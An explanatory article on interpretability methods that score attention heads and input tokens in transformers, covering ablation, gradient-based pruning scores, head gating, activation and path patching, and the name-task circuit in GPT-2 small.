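# Attributing Model Decisions to Attention Heads and to Input Tokens

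## Two places to look for the cause of an output

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Attribution is the study of what such a prediction depended on. Researchers can score either the input tokens or the attention heads, which are the units inside the network that carry information from one token's position to another's.

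The two kinds of score come from different research communities. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace input scoring to explainable AI and component scoring to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks into algorithms that people can follow. They argue that both communities use the same techniques (perturbing something, taking a gradient, fitting a linear approximation) and differ mainly in what they score. Token scores and head scores are even more closely related, since both can start from the same sum.

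### A sentence with two names

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied sentences of this form in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The task is called indirect object identification, and a simple rule solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

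A transformer gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", measures the model's success. Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names, but the right name's average probability was only 49% because other continuations compete with it. The logit difference ignores those continuations and measures only the model's preference between the two names. It would stay the same if a change to the model lowered both names' probabilities by the same factor.

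For this sentence, we can ask which words and which heads mattered. A reader who knows the rule can guess the words, but the heads are harder to guess. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads.

### One sum, grouped by head or by token

Each token enters the network as a vector, its embedding, at its own position. Every layer adds to that vector, and the running sum at a position is called the residual stream. A layer consists of a set of attention heads, which work in parallel, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network. The MLP works on one position at a time, so information about Mary can reach the last position only through attention heads. After the final layer, the model normalises the vector at the last position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get the logits.

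*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made this additive picture standard. Programmers usually implement attention by stacking the heads' results and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head turns the same computation into a sum over heads that act independently. In a model with no MLPs, such as the tiny ones in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), the final residual stream is exactly the embeddings plus the heads' outputs.

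What one head *h* adds at position *i* is itself a sum, over the position *i* and all earlier ones:

$$\text{head}_h(i) = \sum_{j \le i} a^{h}_{ij}\, x_j W_V^{h} W_O^{h}$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at source position *j* as the layer receives it; the formula omits the normalisation applied first. The matrix $W_V$ turns $x_j$ into a value vector, often of only 64 or 128 numbers, and the output matrix $W_O$ expands that vector back to the width of the stream. The attention weight $a_{ij}$ scales the result. The head computes these weights by taking the dot product of a query vector from position *i* with a key vector from each position *j*, then applying a softmax, which makes the weights positive and sum to 1.

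A whole layer of attention adds up its heads, which gives a double sum:

$$\text{attention}(i) = \sum_{h} \sum_{j \le i} a^{h}_{ij}\, x_j W_V^{h} W_O^{h}$$

The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) labels the two summation signs "sum over heads" and "sum over tokens". The order of addition makes no difference. The example has 14 tokens, counting the comma, so at its last position each layer of GPT-2 small adds 12 × 14 = 168 terms. These terms form a grid with a row for each head and a column for each source position. The sum of a row is that head's output, and the sum of a column is what the layer takes from that position through all its heads.

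These terms are still vectors. To see what they do to the answer, take the dot product of each with the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John". Each cell becomes a number, positive if it pushes toward "Mary". With three heads, three source positions and invented numbers, the grid might look like this:

| | "Mary" | first "John" | second "John" | Sum for the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
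| Head A | +3.0 | −0.3 | −0.2 | +2.5 |
| Head B | −2.0 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −1.5 |
| Head C | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Sum for the position | +1.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +1.2 |

Both margins add up to +1.2, but the bottom row shows one word with a moderate effect, while the right-hand column shows two strong heads with opposite effects, which the bottom row doesn't show. A similar pattern occurs in the real model. In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) computed such a grid for late layers of GPT-2 small on the name task. They found that some heads drew on the correct name to raise its logit, while others drew on the same name to lower it.

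A more serious oddity in the table is that the second "John" scores almost nothing, even though it determines the answer. If it were replaced with "Mary", the sentence should end in "John". A word can affect the output in two ways, and the cells count only the first, in which a head carries the word's content forward. The word can also change where heads attend, through the queries and keys, but the cells miss this effect because they take the attention weights as given. Elhage and colleagues describe when this arithmetic holds. If an attention-only model is run once to record its attention weights and again with those weights frozen, the logits become a linear function of the tokens, whereas in an ordinary run changing a word also changes the weights.

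Ferrando and colleagues warn that by the later layers, the residual stream at each position holds a mixture of several input tokens, so the columns don't correspond exactly to words either. A contribution from the position of "store" may not be a contribution from the word "store". A token score therefore has to trace the mixture back to the input.

The rows raise the question of what size and kind of unit should receive a score. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports experiments on transformers trained to track several independent hidden factors in a sequence, a task for which the correct computation is known in advance. That computation fixes only the combined contribution of the heads, and the heads need not divide the work by factor. A row sum may therefore be valid even if the unit it scores does no separate job.

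### Effects and interventions

A token attribution estimates how much each input token (or sentence) influenced a given output. Head importance estimates how much the output, or the model's loss, depends on each attention head. Either score can come from a single run of the model, as the sums in the grid do. Measuring a causal effect requires comparing two runs. In the second run, we replace one part of the computation with a specified alternative and recompute everything that depends on it. The causal effect is the resulting change in a chosen output. Scores are faithful to the extent that they match effects measured this way.

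The obvious ways to intervene on a token are to delete the word or replace it, and the two test different things. Without its second "John" the example reads "the store, gave a drink to", which is hardly grammatical, so any change in the output may reflect both the missing word and the odd phrasing. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) lists unrealistic inputs of this sort among the known weaknesses of perturbation methods. Replacing the second "John" with another name keeps the sentence grammatical. If the new name is "Mary", the right answer changes from Mary to John, and if it is a third name, the sentence gives no reason to prefer either.

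The usual intervention on an attention head is ablation, in which the experimenter leaves the input unchanged and overwrites the head's output with one of several possible replacements.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiplied each head's term in the sum by a switch, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The method is simple and needs no other data. But zero is an arbitrary value, as Wang and colleagues point out, and later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. Removing that constant may make them fail for reasons unrelated to names. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge when developers train models to reason, still uses zero ablation, but treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are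 removed completely.

Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps what is constant, so the choice of set determines what the experiment tests. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences from the same templates but with three unrelated names. Every original sentence contains one name twice, so averaging over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, which is half of the solution.

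Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output from a run on another input, drawn at random. The later layers then receive a vector of a kind the model really produces. The results are noisy because one draw can differ a good deal from the next, and the replacement vector may carry information from that other input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement does damage. Deletion removes information the model was using, while spoofing adds information that is false or contradicts the rest of the stream. Measuring how much a head contributes requires the effect of deletion alone, but every ablation measures some mix of both.

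There remains the question of how far the change may spread. The total effect of an intervention is the whole change in the output when every later component responds to it. The direct effect is the change when all other components keep the values they had in the original run, so that only the path from the head straight to the logits is open. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the two like this, for an output *Y*, an input *x*, a unit *Z* set to a new value *z′*, and all other units *M*:

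$$\text{TE} = Y(x \mid do(Z = z')) - Y(x)$$

$$\text{DE} = Y(x \mid do(Z = z',\, M = M(x))) - Y(x)$$

A head that writes at the position of the second "John" has no direct effect on the word that follows "to", because it writes into a different residual stream. Its total effect may still be large, since a later head can move the information to the last position. For a head at the last position, the row sum in the grid measures the direct effect. Zeroing the head lowers the logit difference by that sum if everything else, including the scale of the final normalisation, is held fixed.

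McGrath and colleagues compared total and direct effects for whole attention layers and MLP layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact. The two measures agreed poorly except in late layers. Ablation also disturbs whatever depends on the ablated part, yet for most prompts and layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, because later components compensated for part of the loss. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effects.

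Researchers still use the projection onto the logits despite its limits. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) do not assume that it decomposes the true effect of an intervention, because of normalisation and downstream interactions. They prove that it predicts the result of ablation up to an error term, which the architecture does not guarantee to be small. So in Pythia-410M, an open model with 384 heads, they used the projection to shortlist 192 heads and chose among those using actual interventions.

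### Right or wrong relative to what

We can judge whether a head's score is correct only after specifying the intervention it is supposed to predict. A head can have a large direct effect under zero ablation but a negligible total effect under resampling, so a score that correctly predicts one will be wrong about the other. One common reason for such a gap is redundancy, where several heads can each supply the same information.

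Li and Janson ranked the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small by how much ablating each one hurt performance on the name task. They compared the rankings from several ablation methods with one from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation with the counterfactual ranking was 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resample ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. They also searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. For the median component, that constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, so most of the damage measured by zero ablation for that component is spoofing. Zero ablation therefore looks like a poor guide to what a head contributes to this task, though it may be the right test for someone who plans to delete the head.

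The replacement value is only one of the choices that define an ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six, including which token positions the ablation covers and whether it destroys the signal in a normal run or restores it in a corrupted one. The paper compared seven well-known circuit studies and found no two with the same combination. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution all change the result but still often go unmentioned.

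Besides ablating a head, researchers can increase its attention to a particular word. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a head that attends from one word to another, a head whose attention to that word the model relies on (forcing the weight down to 0.01 lowers accuracy), and a head that would help if it attended to that word more (forcing the weight up to 0.99 raises accuracy). The study found that a head's average attention to a word does not necessarily track the model's performance.

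To compare the effect of a word with that of a head, an experimenter can replace the second "John" with another name, then run the original sentence while giving a single head the output it had in the altered run. Both experiments test the same change of information, so their effects on the logit difference are comparable. Deleting the word and zeroing the head would also produce two numbers, but they would measure unrelated things.

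## Scoring heads by masking and pruning them

Much of the early work on head importance aimed to find attention heads that engineers could delete to save memory and computing time. Deleting heads, known as pruning, is also a direct way to test a head score, because researchers can remove the lowest-scoring heads and measure how well the rest of the model performs.

A head can be important on average over a dataset, for one particular output, or as part of a set of heads that suffices for a task. Removing a head that only copies names will hardly change a model's average performance on a collection of recipes, but it may ruin its output for the sentence about Mary and John. If another head copies names equally well, removing either one alone has little effect even on that sentence, and a sufficient set needs only one of them.

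### The slope of the loss

The most direct score for a head is the change in performance when its mask, the on/off switch on its output, goes from 1 to 0. Measuring this takes a separate evaluation of the model for every head. Michel and colleagues proposed a cheaper score that requires no removals. They let the mask variable $\xi_h$ vary continuously and ask how steeply the loss changes as it moves away from 1. The loss is the penalty that training minimises, typically the negative log-probability of the correct output. Their score is the average size of that slope over *N* inputs from the data, $x_1$ to $x_N$:

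$$I_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x_n)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

To compute it, write $u_h = \xi_h\,\text{Att}_h(x)$ for what head *h* contributes to its layer on input *x*. The mask affects the loss only through $u_h$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} = \left(\frac{\partial u_h}{\partial \xi_h}\right)^{T}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial u_h} = \text{Att}_h(x)^{T}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\, \text{Att}_h(x)}$$

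The last step holds because the mask is 1 in the intact model, so $u_h$ and $\text{Att}_h(x)$ are the same vector. The score is therefore the dot product of the head's output and the gradient. Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as the corresponding component of the output grows. A head gets a high score if its output is large and points in a direction to which the loss is sensitive, but scores zero if changes in that direction don't affect the loss. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in training, gives the scores of all heads from one forward and one backward pass per batch of data.

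The slope also estimates how much removing a head would change the loss. Removal lowers the head's mask from 1 to 0, so if the loss were linear in the mask, it would change by exactly minus the slope. With a slope of −0.3, for example, removal would raise the loss by 0.3. This is only an approximation because the loss usually curves between 1 and 0.

Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial. Without it, a head's helpful effects on some inputs cancel its harmful effects on others. If the slope is −0.4 on half the inputs and +0.4 on the other half, the plain average is zero, while the average of the absolute values is 0.4. But the average change in loss from removing this head would also be about zero. With the absolute value, the score therefore reflects more how much a head typically matters for single outputs and less whether it can be spared on average. The absolute value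 also discards the sign, so a head that consistently does harm scores as high as one that consistently helps, and pruning the lowest-scoring heads first will keep both.

### Removing one head, then many

Michel and colleagues tested two models. One was a large English-to-French translation transformer, in which an encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation. The other was BERT, a 2018 Google model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, which they fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

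"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" first zeroed heads one at a time. The translation model had a BLEU score of 36.05 (BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100). Only 8 of the 96 heads in its encoder changed this score significantly when removed alone, and four of those removals improved it. The largest loss was 0.53 points. The paper then removed all but the best head from one layer at a time. Any one layer of BERT could lose its other 11 heads without a significant drop in accuracy. Most layers of the translation model also worked well with one head, but reducing the last layer of encoder-decoder attention to one head lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points.

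To see whether the results depended on the test data, Michel and colleagues repeated the single-head removals on a second test set from another domain. For both models, the effects of removing each head correlated above 0.5 between the two sets, and the heads with the largest effects tended to be the same. Their conclusion that the most important heads are "universally" important seems too strong, because a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variance and both test sets were for the same task.

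Then they removed heads from the whole network in steps of 10%, starting with the lowest gradient scores. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% without noticeable harm, but performance fell sharply beyond that. Versions of BERT fine-tuned on other tasks could lose as many as 50% or 60%. Removing half of BERT's heads sped it up by as much as 17.5%.

Michel and colleagues also tried pruning heads in order of the measured effect of removing each one alone, and this did worse than pruning by the gradient score. That is surprising, because the gradient only approximates the effect of a removal. They had measured the single-removal effects on the same data they used to test the pruned models, so no order could have beaten this one if the effects of removing heads simply added up. The result therefore shows that they do not.

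There are at least two reasons why they might not. One is the measure of performance. Suppose a model prefers the right answer by a margin of 1.0, and three heads contribute 0.4 each. Removing any one of them leaves a margin of 0.6, so the answer stays right and accuracy doesn't change. Removing all three makes the margin −0.2, and the answer is wrong. The effects on accuracy don't add up, even though the contributions to the margin do. A gradient of the loss is sensitive to changes in the margin, which may be part of its advantage. The other reason is that heads interact. If two heads supply the same information, the loss itself may not change until both are gone, and neither removing one head nor taking a gradient in the intact model will reveal much of their joint effect.

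Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, derive a condition under which single scores do add up. For a set *R* of removed heads in one layer, they bound the average increase in loss by

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \;\le\; \sum_{h \in R} I_h \;+\; \frac{\beta}{2} \sum_{h \in R} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \text{Att}_h(x) \rVert^2$$

where β is the maximum curvature of the loss. The first sum is what adding up the gradient scores would predict. The second is the margin of error, which is small if the loss is nearly straight or the removed outputs are small. Each removal adds to it, so the guarantee weakens as pruning proceeds.

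Choi and colleagues argue that the first sum usually dominates. Even so, BERT's accuracy fell suddenly when they pruned it by gradient score. In one sentence that the pruned model misclassified, some of the deleted heads had attended strongly to the words that carried the sentiment. They therefore combined the gradient score with attention entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention, to keep heads that focus on a few tokens. This improved model quality by up to 15.2% over the gradient score alone. But they tuned the weight between the two terms for each task and compression level, so some of the gain may come from the tuning.

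If a head's effect depends on which other heads remain, one remedy is to recompute the scores after every removal. *Greedy-Gnorm* (Guo and Sheridan, 2026) does this with a different gradient score. For each head, it takes the gradients of the size of the model's output with respect to the head's query, key and value matrices, and multiplies the lengths of the three gradients. It removes the head with the lowest product, recomputes all the scores and repeats. As expected, removing one head changed the gradients of others, including heads in other layers.

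They pruned four models from the BERT family. BERT's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of financial texts fell from 96.82% to 90.08% when only about 20% of its heads were left. RoBERTa's accuracy on tweets fell only from 87.80% to 86.40%, even though it had lost 245 of its 384 heads, according to the paper's parameter counts. Removing the highest-scoring heads first made accuracy collapse quickly, which is good evidence that the score is informative.

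The experiments don't establish that recomputing the scores helps. Guo and Sheridan compared their method with random pruning, with pruning by attention entropy computed once at the start, and with reversed versions of both rankings. They did not test their own score without recomputation or compare it with the score of Michel and colleagues, so the advantage over entropy could come entirely from using gradients. Recomputing also requires a new round of backward passes for every head removed, which loses much of the computational saving that made gradient scores attractive.

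### Scoring a head for one output

A head's average over a dataset says little about why the model gave a particular answer. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, score heads on single inputs, and go down to the individual attention weights within each head. For head *h* with attention matrix $A_h$, their score is

$$\text{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha$$

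Here *F* is the model's output, usually the probability of the correct label, *A* holds the attention matrices of all heads in one layer, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The method gradually scales all the layer's attention weights from zero up to their actual values and averages the gradient along the way. Hao and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps. The result is a matrix for each head, with a score for each pair of token positions.

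This applies integrated gradients, a method first developed for scoring inputs. It reduces a weakness of the plain gradient, which is measured only at the endpoint. When the model already assigns its answer a probability near 1, a small change to one attention weight may make no difference there, even though the attention as a whole produced that probability. Averaging the gradient along the path includes points where the output is still changing. With an exact integral, the scores of all the heads in a layer sum to the difference between the output with full attention and the output with none.

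In one example, BERT judged that two sentences contradict each other. One head put a lot of attention on the marker that separates the sentences, but those weights got low attribution scores, meaning they had little effect on the answer. The highest scores went to the smaller weights linking "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other.

Hao and colleagues scored each head by taking the largest entry of its matrix and averaging it over 200 held-out examples. When they used this measure to prune all but 10% of BERT's heads, the model scored about 60% on a three-way sentence-inference test, compared with about 40% when they used the gradient score of Michel and colleagues. Overall, they describe the two methods as competitive with each other.

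A head that can be removed for one task may be needed for another. Head scores correlated strongly between datasets that involved comparing the meanings of two sentences, but different heads were important for classifying sentiment.

### Finding a set of heads that suffices

Ranking heads one by one is an indirect way to find a small set that does the job. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, search for the set directly, by having training decide which heads to drop. They multiply each head's output by a gate and add to the training loss a penalty on the number of open gates:

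$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \phi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}(\theta, \phi) + \lambda \sum_h \bigl(1 - P(g_h = 0 \mid \phi_h)\bigr)$$

The first term is the ordinary translation loss, and the sum is the expected number of heads still in use. A count has no useful gradient, so each gate is a random variable between 0 and 1 that has a nonzero probability of being exactly 0 or exactly 1, and training adjusts the parameters φ of its distribution. Raising λ closes more gates. Nearly all gates ended up fully open or fully closed, so it is clear which heads were kept.

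They applied this to English-to-Russian translation models with 48 encoder heads. Pruning all but 4 heads from a model trained on film subtitles lowered its score by 0.25 BLEU. A model trained on more complex text, including longer sentences, stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the full model with 10 heads. The last heads pruned mostly had a recognisable function, such as attending to the next word or linking a verb to its subject.

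These figures look far better than the 20% that Michel and colleagues could remove from their translation model, but the experiments differ because Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder's weights as the gates closed. The remaining heads could therefore take over the functions of those that were removed, and heads that had tracked positions did begin to track syntax as well. The result shows that a translation encoder can work with a few heads after its weights adjust, not that the original encoder was using only those few.

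*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by freezing the model's weights and training only the gates. Each head has one gate, a number between 0 and 1 that scales its output, and training adjusts the gates to maximise the probability of the correct text in a dataset. A gate that ends up near 1 can mean either that the head helps or that it has no effect, so training didn't lower its gate.

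To tell these cases apart, they first fit the gates with no push toward 0 or 1, then continue fitting twice from that solution. One continuation adds a slight push toward 1, giving gates $G^+$, and the other a slight push toward 0, giving $G^-$. A head whose gate stays high under both is *facilitating*. A head whose gate stays low under both is *interfering*, since the model does better without it even with a push to keep it. A head whose gate follows the push is *irrelevant*. The scores are $G^-$ for facilitation, $1 - G^+$ for interference and $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$ for irrelevance.

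They fitted gates for four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three kinds of task, ten times each with different random seeds. To check the classes, they switched heads off in order of their scores, starting from the gates in $G^+$. Removing facilitating heads lowered the probability of the correct text, removing irrelevant ones left it about the same, and removing interfering ones raised it. The table counts a head as facilitating or irrelevant if its score is at least 0.5, and its ranges cover the four models.

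| Task | Facilitating, overall | Irrelevant, overall | Facilitating in all ten fits | Facilitating in at least one fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 63.0% | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Common sense | 27.4% | 64.6% | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 39.0% | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

For syntax, about a quarter of the heads facilitate the task in a typical fit, but almost none do so in every fit, and more than two thirds do so in at least one (last two columns). Mathematics has a larger core of heads that recur in every fit. Nam and colleagues infer that the models contain several sufficient sets of heads with little overlap, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. That is plausible, though some of the variation may come from fits that settled on poor solutions. When a task has several sufficient sets, a head that is necessary in one may be superfluous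 in another, so its importance depends on the set.

Nam and colleagues used a variant of the method to look for heads that serve one way of presenting a task but not another. They fitted one set of gates to preserve performance when the prompt gives ten examples and destroy it when the prompt states the task as an instruction, and another set to do the reverse. They fitted the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth. When the held-out task was turning singular nouns into plurals, the gates meant to preserve performance with examples reduced accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0%, and accuracy with examples only from 98% to 92%. The gates meant to preserve performance with instructions reduced accuracy with examples to 0%, but they also reduced accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%. Some heads apparently serve only one format, but the separation is far from complete.

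Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, search for a set of heads with built-in redundancy. Their minimum sufficient head circuit is the smallest set for which, after all its heads are removed, restoring *any* K of them brings performance back above a threshold. Checking every set is infeasible, so they first find the layers whose removal reduces performance most, then discard heads from those layers using random samples.

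They ran the search with K set to 10 on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, using three tasks: judging grammar, checking sums and checking word problems. The heads they found varied over 20 trials, which again suggests that several sets of heads can perform the same function. A few heads appeared in almost every trial for grammar and for sums, with little overlap between tasks.

However, "sufficient" is a weak standard here. Chowdhary and colleagues set the threshold a quarter of the way from the damaged model's score to the intact model's. For sums, those scores were 0.55 and 0.99, so a set passed at about 0.66, while guessing would score 0.5. The score also measures whether a simple classifier can read the right answer from the model's final layer, so a model could pass and still answer wrongly.

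### Pruning models that reason step by step

Recent work applies head scores to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One wrong step can spoil the rest of the answer, so a head that looks expendable on single predictions might matter more in these models. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the single-removal score, which is the average increase in loss when they zero one head's output. They measure it on 128 to 256 problems from each of three reasoning benchmarks, split the problems into three or five groups, and take the median across groups, because removing a head occasionally causes a very large loss on a few examples.

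They found that when they deleted whole heads by this score, a few mistaken deletions did severe damage. Their method, Causal Attribution Pruning, therefore deletes individual weights. It rescales the head scores to run from 1 to 10, multiplies the size of each weight by the score of the head it belongs to, and deletes the weights with the smallest products. MLP weights don't belong to any head, so they get the average score of the heads in their layer.

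The comparison is with Wanda, a pruning method that multiplies each weight's size by the strength of the signal it receives. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy in per cent was:

| Benchmark | Intact model | Wanda, 10% of weights removed | Causal Attribution Pruning, 10% | Wanda, 20% | Causal Attribution Pruning, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.5 | 59.5 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 65.4 |
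| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 69.5 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 60.5 | 63.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 81.1 | 68.7 | 74.2 | 43.9 | 70.8 |

With Mistral-7B-Instruct included, the new method won 9 of 12 comparisons at these two levels, mostly by small margins. At 50% it broke down on Llama-3, scoring 6.9% on StrategyQA against 51.7% for Wanda, but on Mistral it outperformed Wanda on all three benchmarks. Sheth and colleagues attribute the breakdown to their crude treatment of the MLPs.

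Single cells in the table are not very reliable, since Wanda's accuracy on GSM8K is 12.6 points higher with 20% of the weights removed than with 10%. There is also no run with every head's score set to 1, which would amount to pruning by weight size alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the head scores.

A score of this kind also depends on which tokens are included in the loss. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, tested this on four models from the Qwen2.5 family, two of them trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The task was again GSM8K, and the score was the rise in loss under mean ablation. When the loss was measured on the final answer, it was almost zero in all four models, because a model has usually stated the answer already in its reasoning and only has to copy it. The resulting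 scores therefore mostly measure copying, and in the two R1-trained models a single head held at least 96% of the total importance.

Scoring the reasoning tokens instead gave a much better pruning order. At the point where pruning in that order had halved the model's accuracy, pruning by answer-token scores left accuracy a further 27.6 percentage points lower in one 1.5-billion-parameter model and 32.2 points lower in the other. Three repetitions were too few to establish a difference for the two 7-billion-parameter models, where the estimates were +20.5 and −1.1 points, with wide margins of error.

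Even with the better scores, removing only 12% to 15% of heads cut accuracy in half. BERT could lose 40% of its heads with no noticeable harm, though the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison. Mishra also tried removing just the top-scoring head, which lowered accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6% in the smaller R1-trained model and from 68.8% to 1.4% in the larger one. Mishra draws no conclusion from this test because it had few controls. The comparison used three heads picked at random from the larger model's early layers, and removing one of them lowered accuracy by 45.4 points.

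## Swapping a head's activation between two runs

Deleting a head removes everything it contributes, whether or not it is relevant to the task. Activation patching is a more selective test. It replaces the head's output with the same head's output on another prompt, which removes only the information that differs between the two prompts.

### Two prompts and a swap

An activation is any vector that the network computes on the way to its answer. Here it is the output of one head, either at a single token position or at all of them. The *clean* prompt is one on which the model shows the behaviour, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The *corrupted* prompt changes one detail, for example by making Mary the giver. The experiment then has four steps:

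1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the head's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and record a metric, such as the logit difference.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the head's output with the stored vector and let all later layers respond.
4. Subtract the metric in step 2 from the metric in step 3.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, write this effect for a head *h* and a metric $\mathcal{L}$ as

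$$I(h) = \mathcal{L}\bigl(x_{\text{clean}} \mid do(h \leftarrow h(x_{\text{corr}}))\bigr) - \mathcal{L}(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Swapping a head's activation measures its total effect, with the head's output on the corrupted prompt as the new value. If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 2.0, the effect is −1.5.

The two prompts should line up token for token, so that each position plays the same part in both. The choice of corrupted prompt largely determines what the experiment measures. Making Mary the giver reverses the right answer, so the swap finds heads that carry information about which name occurs twice. If the corrupted prompt instead has a random name in place of one of the originals, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025, *MIB*).

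Heads that do the same thing on both prompts get a score near zero, however much the model depends on them. For example, a head that registers that a person's name should come next would have nearly the same output in both runs. Activation patching can't detect it with this pair of prompts, but ablation might.

### Needed or enough

Researchers can make the swap in either direction. Copying a corrupted value into a clean run ("noising") tests whether the model needs what the head supplies. Copying a clean value into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether the head's information is enough to bring the behaviour back. The usual score for denoising is the fraction of the gap that the swap closes:

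$$\text{restoration} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{patched}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}}}$$

If the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one, a swap that raises the corrupted run's logit difference to 0 closes half the gap.

The two directions of swapping can lead to opposite conclusions about the same head. Suppose a later component acts only when it receives signals from two heads at once. Corrupting either head in a clean run destroys the behaviour, so both are needed. Restoring only one in a corrupted run has no effect because the other signal is still missing, so neither is enough alone. If the two heads are interchangeable, corrupting one has no effect, but restoring one recovers the behaviour. Whether a head is needed or enough therefore depends on what the rest of the network is doing in that run.

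### Following one path

A large effect shows that a head matters but not where its output goes. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced for their study of the name task, measures the effect of a head along one route. Suppose we want to know whether head A affects the answer by changing the queries of head B:

1. Run the clean prompt with A's output set to its corrupted value and all other attention heads frozen at their clean outputs. A's change can now reach B only through the residual stream and the MLPs. Store B's query.
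2. Run the clean prompt again with everything intact except B's query, which takes the stored value. Let everything after B respond, and measure the logit difference.

If B is the logits, path patching measures something close to the direct effect of A, except that MLPs between A and the logits may still react.

### The circuit for the name task

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer, first patching the path from each head to the logits, then the paths into the heads they had found, and so on towards the input. The corrupted prompts used three unrelated names. Each head has two numbers, one for its layer and one for the head within that layer, both counted from 0.

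Only a few heads, all in late layers, had a strong effect on the logits. Corrupting heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply. At the last position, these heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name ("Mary"). To check that they copy what they attend to, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position, multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, and read off the logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They named these heads *name movers*. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these *negative name movers* keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

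To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John", Wang and colleagues patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. These *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John) attend from the last position mostly to the second "John". When Wang and colleagues corrupted what all four heads send to the name movers, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

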